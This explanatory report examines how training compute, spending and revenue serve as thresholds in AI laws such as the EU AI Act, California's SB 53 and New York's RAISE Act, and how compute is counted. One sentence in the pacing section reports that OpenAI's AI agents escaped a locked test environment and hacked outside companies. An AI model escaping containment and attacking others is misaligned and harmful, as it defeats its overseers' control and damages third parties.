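# Compute, spending and release timelines as thresholds in AI regulation

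## What a regulatory threshold does

A regulatory threshold is the value of a measurable quantity at which a legal duty or limit begins to apply. Tax codes have income thresholds, and environmental codes have emission thresholds. Lawmakers writing rules for advanced artificial intelligence mostly use computing power or money. For example, the EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, exceeds 10^25 FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. These thresholds are meant to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the few companies that can afford to build them.

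Since the middle of 2026, AI company staff and policy researchers have proposed using the same quantities more ambitiously, to slow AI development. A quantity that works tolerably for choosing which models to inspect may work badly for slowing development.

### How developers make a large model

Before training a large model, the developer sets a budget, decides how big the model should be and how much data to train it on, and secures the chips. Those choices largely determine how much arithmetic the first stage of training requires, so the developer can estimate its compute and cost before it starts.

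That first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. The resulting model is good at continuing a document but is not yet much of an assistant. The developer can now measure pretraining loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks and rewards it for doing them well. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. The compute total becomes final only when this stage ends. Testers can then measure what the finished model can do, although they can get an early estimate by testing unfinished versions.

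A model's public release date is the easiest of these facts to observe but the last to arrive, and revenue from the model comes only afterwards. This delay matters more than it used to because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and a model can do that work inside the company before its release.

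Models also use compute after release. Every answer uses inference compute, the operations needed to run a trained model, and a model that reasons at length before answering can often solve problems that it would fail if it answered at once. A count of training compute includes neither inference compute nor the improvement that comes from longer reasoning.

### Why regulators use a stand-in for risk

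Regulators ultimately care about how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Some industries have rules that address this directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

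Nobody can produce comparable figures for AI with much confidence. Engineers have decades of records on how aircraft fail at a single task, whereas a general-purpose model does thousands of things, and the same skill that helps a chemist develop a drug might help a terrorist develop a toxin. The harm also depends on who has access to the model and how well society has prepared. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged risk estimates to be "still highly unreliable".

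Regulators therefore use proxies for risk that are easier to observe. One is a model's capabilities, which testers can evaluate more easily than they can estimate risk, though a capable model may do no harm if it is used carefully. Another is training compute, which has tended to rise with capability and which a developer can add up. Compute is easier to measure than capabilities but less closely connected to harm. Because neither proxy tracks harm exactly, relying on them leads to two kinds of error.

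| | The model is dangerous | The model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the threshold** | Rightly covered | Wrongly caught: the developer tests and reports for nothing |
| **Below the threshold** | Wrongly missed: nobody has to look at it | Rightly left alone |

A compute threshold could wrongly cover a large model that its developer trained inefficiently, and could wrongly exclude a small model that learned from the outputs of a much stronger one, a technique called distillation.

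If a threshold is lowered, fewer dangerous models escape regulation, but more harmless ones are covered. Raising it does the reverse. Only a better indicator reduces both errors at once. Where to set the threshold therefore depends on how much work crossing it creates for a developer. It can be low if developers only have to fill in a form, but there is a case for setting it higher if they have to do months of testing. Actual rules have not always followed this logic. The EU attached heavier duties to a lower threshold than the one in a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded. The US order mainly required notices and reports, and only above 10^26 operations.

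Regulation still needs thresholds, because a law has to specify whom it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, calls them "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises policymakers to decide what a rule should achieve before choosing its threshold. For instance, the number of users might be a sensible threshold for a rule about a product's spread, but it would clearly be the wrong one for a rule about dangerous research inside a company.

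### Filters and limits

An indicator can serve as a filter or as a limit. A filter only selects the models or companies that must be examined or must report. A limit is a line that developers may not cross, or may cross only under set conditions.

Koessler and colleagues argued early on that regulators should use training compute only as an "initial filter". Compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, but developers can forecast it before training starts, so regulators can use it to decide where to look and when to ask for precautions such as better security. In their view, regulators should not use it to decide whether a training run or a release may go ahead.

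Koessler and colleagues would mainly use capability thresholds to decide whether a model needs further safeguards, possibly including a pause. These thresholds describe something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies of this kind in 2024. Risk thresholds, which state how much likelihood and severity of harm is too much, would be the ideal basis for the decision if anyone could estimate risk well. Until then, the researchers would use risk thresholds mostly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then map how a capability could lead to actual harm, then look for the level of capability at which the risk would become too great without safeguards. The researchers also note that a company that must stay under a risk threshold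 has an incentive to produce low estimates.

Using compute only as a filter seems right when the threshold applies to the training of a single model. A filter leads to a further inspection, so if the model turns out to be harmless, the mistake has only wasted some of the inspectors' effort and the developer's money. A pure limit applies without that second stage, and companies reorganise their work around it. If a government capped training compute, a developer near the cap would keep improving its models through better algorithms, distillation, or longer reasoning at the time of use. After a while, training compute would reveal much less about capability than it did when the government set the cap. Filters distort behaviour too, since some developers will stay just under a reporting threshold to avoid the trouble, but the incentive is weaker because reporting is far less burdensome than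 stopping.

Measures other than compute can also be better suited to forecasting than to regulation. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Limits on AI development became a political issue in the summer of 2026. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause AI development, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or deliberately controlling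 how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI increase, but specified no indicator or number. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and by early August the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 names. The US government has so far responded mostly with voluntary measures. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord, which Basu (2026) described as formalised self-regulation in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The same day Senator Ted Cruz blocked a Democratic bill to create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Members of the Congress elected in November have shown more interest in regulation, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has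 a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill may have to survive a presidential veto.

Others have tried to supply the mechanisms that the letter left open. A week after its publication Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the United States:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally
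- rules on how a company divides its compute between serving customers, safety work and everything else
- a cap on how capable a model may be if a company uses it to automate AI research, for example through a waiting period
- a ceiling on risk, with independent assessors to judge whether a company is under it

They consider the first three imperfect proxies for the actual goal of lowering risk. The fourth is their ideal, partly because it would change what companies build. If permission to proceed depended on assessed risk, a company would have a reason to adopt a safer algorithm even if it were ten times less efficient, which a cap on compute would discourage. But risk assessment is subjective, so this option needs more preparation and is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

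The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), sorts the possibilities differently. Input limits restrict the resources that go into AI progress, safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before it continues, and speed limits cap the progress allowed in a given time. He would combine all three in sequence. He also separates pacing from safety legislation, since someone could oppose substantive safety rules and still want slower progress to give defenders and institutions time to react.

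These writers broadly share the ranking that Koessler and colleagues proposed, with risk as the ideal measure and inputs as the practical one. They disagree about what to do while the ideal measure is immature. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation, and they accept cruder limits to make that possible. Their compute rules govern how a company divides its resources rather than the size of one training run, so the two positions do not directly contradict each other. The main question is whether a few years without any limits would do more damage than limits that distort companies' decisions. People who expect AI to automate AI research very soon will probably prefer the crude limits.

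### Five tests of an indicator

Five questions help in judging any indicator, and a bad answer does more damage in a limit than in a filter.

A useful indicator rises when models become more capable and stays roughly constant when they do not. Even an indicator that tracked capability perfectly would not fully measure risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how able they are to do it.

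Whether a regulator can know the measure a threshold uses in time depends on the decision to be made. The bill that Cruz blocked would have given the new board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. That might be early enough to find a fault before the public gets the model, but it could be too late to affect how the developer uses the model internally. A regulator who wants to stop a training run needs a figure that exists before the run begins, and planned compute and planned spending are almost the only ones that do.

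Thresholds differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can confirm a release date, but outsiders currently have to take the companies' word for most other measures. Anthropic itself concedes that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs", and it plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A limit on anything internal would probably need similar arrangements at every company it covered.

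Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game, though popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. A company might relabel research as customer service, or report the count accurately but reach the same capability by a method the count leaves out. Capability scores have a similar weakness because a developer can train for a known test, so Lifland and colleagues would include some private tests. Companies are more tempted to game a threshold when the stakes are higher, so good behaviour under a reporting duty is weak evidence that they would behave well under a cap.

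Algorithmic efficiency rises as methods and data improve, which means a given capability requires less compute. Increasingly capable models can therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips push more ordinary models above it, so the threshold can be too high to cover some capable models and too low to exclude ordinary ones. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers provide in advance for changing the value and, if necessary, replacing the metric. Replacing the metric is likely to be harder, because companies and regulators will by then have built their reporting around the old one.

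## The thresholds written into law

Four laws use training compute to identify frontier models: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the other three set theirs at 10^26. None of the laws forbids developers to exceed its threshold, which only determines which models its frontier rules cover. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned some releases.

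### Where 10^26 and $100 million came from

The higher figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a separate reporting duty under the order for cloud companies hosting clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but by then legislators had borrowed from it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in US bills to the order.

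SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, added a spending threshold. It would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and, in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, "cost at least $100 million in computing power to train". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and then convened the group that wrote the California Report. New York's legislators reused the $100 million figure in 2025.

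### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators can judge with benchmarks and other technical tools (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this threshold should capture the most advanced models of the moment, which at that time came from a handful of companies.

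The company that puts the model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The second condition probably matters more, because it means the Commission can learn of a particular model while the developer is still training it. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the Act's preamble, which states that training takes considerable planning, so providers should know before they finish that they will exceed the threshold. Neither of the American state laws requires developers to report a particular model during training.

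A provider can contest the presumption, though success is meant to be exceptional under the Act. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the provider must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). This route suits a developer whose large training run went badly, or whose large model performs well only on a narrow range of tasks.

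The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. An annex lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of business users. Of the four laws, only the EU's gives a regulator a direct way to cover a small but dangerous model that the compute threshold misses. But the regulator first has to notice the model, and nobody has to notify it of one below the threshold.

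Classification brings four main duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

Many providers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, which turns "undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the incident's severity.

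These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. EU legislators amended other parts of the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but the consolidated text of 27 July still has 10^25 in Article 51. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation.

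The 2025 guidelines, but not the Act, also include a lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance consultancy, a model above 10^23 FLOP that can generate language falls under the basic rules on transparency, technical documentation and copyright. The figure is indicative, so a model above it can still fall outside the rules if it only does something narrow, such as transcribing speech. Technology's Legal Edge notes that, under the guidelines, a smaller or more efficient variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose.

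### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, classifies developers first by training compute and then by revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that number. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

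Developers in the first group have fairly light duties. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report covering only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks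 committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for and respond to dangerous capabilities, and how they protect a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) from theft. In their transparency reports, they must summarise the risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This last duty seems to deserve more attention than it gets, because it can apply to a model before release.

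The law's penalty clause also depends on the revenue threshold. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that fails to report an incident has broken the law, yet this clause provides no penalty for it.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. A state department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions.

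### New York's RAISE Act, as signed and as amended

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would soon rewrite it. Under the signed version, the New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025), a model counted as a frontier model if it used more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model of this kind also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

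The duties applied to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. This greatly narrowed the distillation rule. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another developer's frontier model would have produced a frontier model under the Act but would have had no duties. The rule would mostly have prevented large developers from treating their own distilled models as exempt.

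A large developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol before releasing a frontier model, publish a redacted copy, keep detailed test records and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also could not have released a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This limit on releases was based on risk, and compute only determined which developers were subject to it. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

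Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The new text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word, with thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. The amendments remove the two cost figures, the distillation rule and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they also narrow the group of developers with the heavier duties and lower the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

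New York kept some rules of its own. Frontier developers of any size have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Before a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, it must also file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, naming its significant owners and its contacts. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The department can also add reporting requirements by regulation, and that power may matter more.

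The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to New York's official code (New York State Senate, 2026).

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Korean act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. Unlike California's law, the Korean act therefore does not cover a system on the basis of compute alone.

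A company above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For now, compliance with the safety duties depends mainly on companies' willingness to cooperate with the ministry.

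### The federal bill

Congress has not enacted a threshold of its own. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

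The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps 10^26 operations as the definition of a frontier model, but sorts companies by spending as well as revenue, both measured over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. For very large developers, government-licensed outside organisations would also assess whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test comes closer than any of the four laws to the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues consider ideal, but it would require someone to estimate the risk.

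The FRONTIER Act's prospects are unclear. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one with similar requirements for transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

| Instrument | Threshold | Main duties | Reports and deadlines | Status in December 2026 |
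|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable); the Commission can designate others | Test the model, reduce systemic risk, secure the model | Notice within two weeks; serious incidents without undue delay | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53, all frontier developers | Over 10^26 | Basic transparency report | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
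| SB 53, large frontier developers | Over 10^26, and revenue over $500 million | Also a safety framework and published risk summaries | Also summaries on internal use, normally every three months | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as signed | Over 10^26 and $100 million of compute, or a distilled model over $5 million | Safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk | Incidents within 72 hours | Replaced by the March 2026 amendments |
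| RAISE Act as amended | Same two tiers as SB 53 | Close to SB 53, plus a disclosure statement for large developers | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Korean AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus further conditions | Manage risk over the system's life | Results to the science ministry | In force since 22 January 2026; no fines in the first year |
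| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26, with two tiers by revenue and AI spending | Framework and audit; licensed assessors for the top tier | Incident reports; yearly audits | Bill, not enacted |

### One developer under each law

A hypothetical independent company sells one general-purpose model in Europe, the United States and South Korea. It used 4 x 10^25 FLOP to train the model and had $300 million of revenue last year.

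In the EU, the model is at four times the threshold, so the Act presumes it poses systemic risk, regardless of the company's modest revenue. The company should have notified the Commission within two weeks of realising that the run would pass 10^25, quite possibly before training began. It must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Like every provider of a general-purpose model, it must also produce technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The maximum fine for ignoring the rules is the fixed 15 million euros, because 3% of the company's turnover would be only $9 million.

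In California the same model is at 40% of the threshold, so the company is not a frontier developer and SB 53 requires nothing of it. The RAISE Act is not yet in force and will not cover the company in January either. In South Korea the safety duties do not apply below 10^26, but other parts of the act do, such as the duty to tell users that they are using generative AI.

Suppose the company then starts training a successor and intends to use 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP. In California, the company becomes a frontier developer on the day the run starts, with the lighter set of duties. If a larger group bought the company, the group's revenue would count too, and could push the company into the heavier tier without any change to the model. In the EU, the company would have the same duties for the successor as for the first model, and would have to submit a separate notification for it.

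None of these laws attaches duties to inference compute. If the company instead leaves the training alone and lets the existing model reason a hundred times longer over each question, the model might become much more capable, but the company's obligations under these thresholds would not change. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds this gap in the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach. The two state laws share it, since their definitions count only training and later modifications. As an illustration of how large the gap could be, not a measurement, Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts. That would put the second model below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The laws do regulate some of what happens after training, such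 as incidents and internal use, but mostly for models already covered because of their training compute.

All four laws also depend on figures the developer supplies. In the hardware paper, Ansari found that neither the EU nor the US order had an independent technical way to check a reported compute total or detect an undisclosed training run. The state laws do not create one. New York's original text even let the company assess its own compute cost, as long as it did so reasonably. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it needs some reason to look. In California, an employee would perhaps be the most likely person to reveal a false count. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. The protection covers only people who work for a frontier developer, so an employee of a company that claims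 to be below 10^26 would have to know that the true figure was higher.

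## How training compute is counted

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends requiring both, because an error in one estimate will often make it disagree with the other.

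### Counting from the model

This method needs the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model trains on. Training compute is roughly six times their product:

training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results. This forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. For every layer, it has to calculate both the change to that layer's parameters and the error signal for the layer before, so the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass,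 or 4 per parameter.

The formula counts only the parameters used to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. If such a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, it needs a tenth of the compute per token of a model that uses all 400 billion.

The formula also leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. This omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 x 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The gap would widen if developers began to train mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

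### Counting from the hardware

The other method multiplies four figures:

training compute = chips x seconds x peak speed x utilisation

Peak speed is the highest number of operations per second that a chip can theoretically perform. For an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, it is close to 10^15 with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak that chips achieve in practice. In language model training it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for other calculations to finish.

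A company can disclose these figures without revealing much about its model. The method also counts every operation on the chips, whatever the training technique, but this is a drawback if a rule excludes some operations.

### One training run, counted both ways

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP.

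Suppose a developer trains a model on 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 6.4 x 10^18 FLOP per second, so a training run of 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days. An inspector who knew the length of the run and the number of chips, along with their peak speed and utilisation, could calculate the same total.

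The developer next uses reinforcement learning. The model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempted answers, and the developer trains it on all of them. Generating each token takes 2 operations per parameter because it requires only a forward pass, while training on it takes 6 for the forward and backward passes together.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 x 400 billion x 15 trillion | 3.6 x 10^25 |
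| Writing answers | 2 x 400 billion x 5 trillion | 0.4 x 10^25 |
| Training on the answers | 6 x 400 billion x 5 trillion | 1.2 x 10^25 |
| Total | | 5.2 x 10^25 |

Reinforcement learning adds 44% to the training compute total. At the same utilisation, it would take the chips another 29 days, and probably longer in practice, because chips tend to run less efficiently when a model is generating text.

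### What belongs in the total

Deciding which operations to include is harder than the arithmetic. Under the EU's guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. For the 10^23 test of whether a model is general-purpose, however, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

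California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act are much less detailed. They name fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but otherwise leave developers to interpret the definition.

Reinforcement learning therefore counts in all three places, but it is less clear whether generating text during it counts too. Under the EU guidelines, a developer must include the forward passes that produce non-public training data, even if it discards most of that data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. The state laws do not address this, and the answer could determine whether a model is covered. Suppose the model in the example generated 75 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept 5 trillion for training. Generating the tokens would take 6 x 10^25 FLOP and bring the total to 1.08 x 10^26. If that compute did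 not count, the total would be 4.8 x 10^25, and the model would not be a frontier model under California's law.

Generating training data can take hundreds of times as much compute as training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 x 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. A state could remove doubt about what counts as training compute by including the compute used to generate training data, whether or not the developer keeps the data.

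The EU rule generally covers synthetic data, meaning training material that a model wrote, but it exempts publicly available synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Erben and colleagues would have exempted any synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, partly so that companies that make their own data are treated the same as those that buy it, though they acknowledge that the Act's preamble explicitly mentions synthetic data generation. Exempting public material creates a gap if a developer can publish its own data, or a half-trained model, just before building on it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest closing this gap by still counting anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before it began work on the new model.

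Developers also run many experiments before a large training run, and some large runs fail. The guidelines exclude these if they contribute only lessons. Erben and colleagues agree, since such lessons resemble the insights that every developer takes from earlier research. Casper and colleagues would count abandoned branches of a project, because they fear that a narrow definition would let companies hide large parts of development. Leaving experiments out seems better for a threshold that applies to one model, because the same experiment may inform a dozen models, and a company's total compute use is a separate question. But the definition should include any run whose weights or outputs go into the final model, even if the run was abandoned.

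The two groups also disagree about whether to count compute used for safety training. Casper and colleagues would exempt training that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. Erben and colleagues think safety training is too hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. The guidelines exempt safety tests but not safety training.

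Chips can work with numbers in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and halving the precision roughly doubles how many operations they can perform per second. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this because, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. The hardware formula still requires the peak speed for the precision the developer used, because using the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would roughly halve the count. A law that counts only FLOP, or floating-point operations, could miss training that uses whole numbers. The 2023 US executive order avoided this by covering "integer or floating-point operations", and the two state laws do the same.

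Developers sometimes merge several models into one by combining their weights. The guidelines count the compute used to produce all of those weights and any existing weights from which a new model starts. They do not explain how to count compute when the merged models were trained from the same earlier model. Erben and colleagues would count the shared compute only once. If a developer trained two copies of the pretrained model in the example for another 0.5 x 10^25 FLOP each and then merged them, the total would be 4.6 x 10^25 FLOP rather than 8.2 x 10^25. Even that total may be too high, because merging usually adds much less capability than the extra compute would suggest.

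Companies often fine-tune a model that somebody else trained. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 5.2 x 10^25 FLOP model, that is about 1.7 x 10^25 FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it must instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 x 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. In the example, this would reduce the cutoff to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, so the company has a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure.

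A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model passes the one-third threshold must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. For other models, its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. The Commission chose a fraction because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It concedes that few modifications currently reach a third.

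Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a lower fraction for a slightly different purpose. They would count fine-tuning toward a model's total compute once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because around that point it improves performance by a statistically significant amount, roughly 2%. The state laws have no such fraction. SB 53 covers companies based on the training runs they start themselves, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model probably remains outside the law. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have explicitly covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 x 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

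Any threshold set as a fraction of the original model's training compute can also miss a chain of companies that each add a modest amount of training. The Commission has some discretion in such cases, since its one-third rule is only indicative and the test is whether the model has changed significantly. A stricter rule would add up the compute used in all modifications since the original release.

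Distillation causes the widest disagreement. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 40 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens generated by the model in the example. Generating the tokens takes 4 x 10^24 FLOP and training the small model takes 1.2 x 10^24, so the total under the guidelines is 5.2 x 10^24, about half the EU threshold. The guidelines leave out the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model, which would raise the total to 5.7 x 10^25.

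An earlier draft of the guidelines did count teacher models, and Casper and colleagues supported it. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 excludes the cost of training the stronger model that helped to teach it. But one large teacher can have dozens of students, and if its compute were counted in full, each of them would appear to be a frontier model, however small. Pistillo and Villalobos instead suggest correcting for the compute that a developer saves by reusing a model, by a factor of up to ten. New York's abandoned rule, which set a lower threshold for distilled models, would also avoid the problem.

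### How accurate the estimate must be, and when it is due

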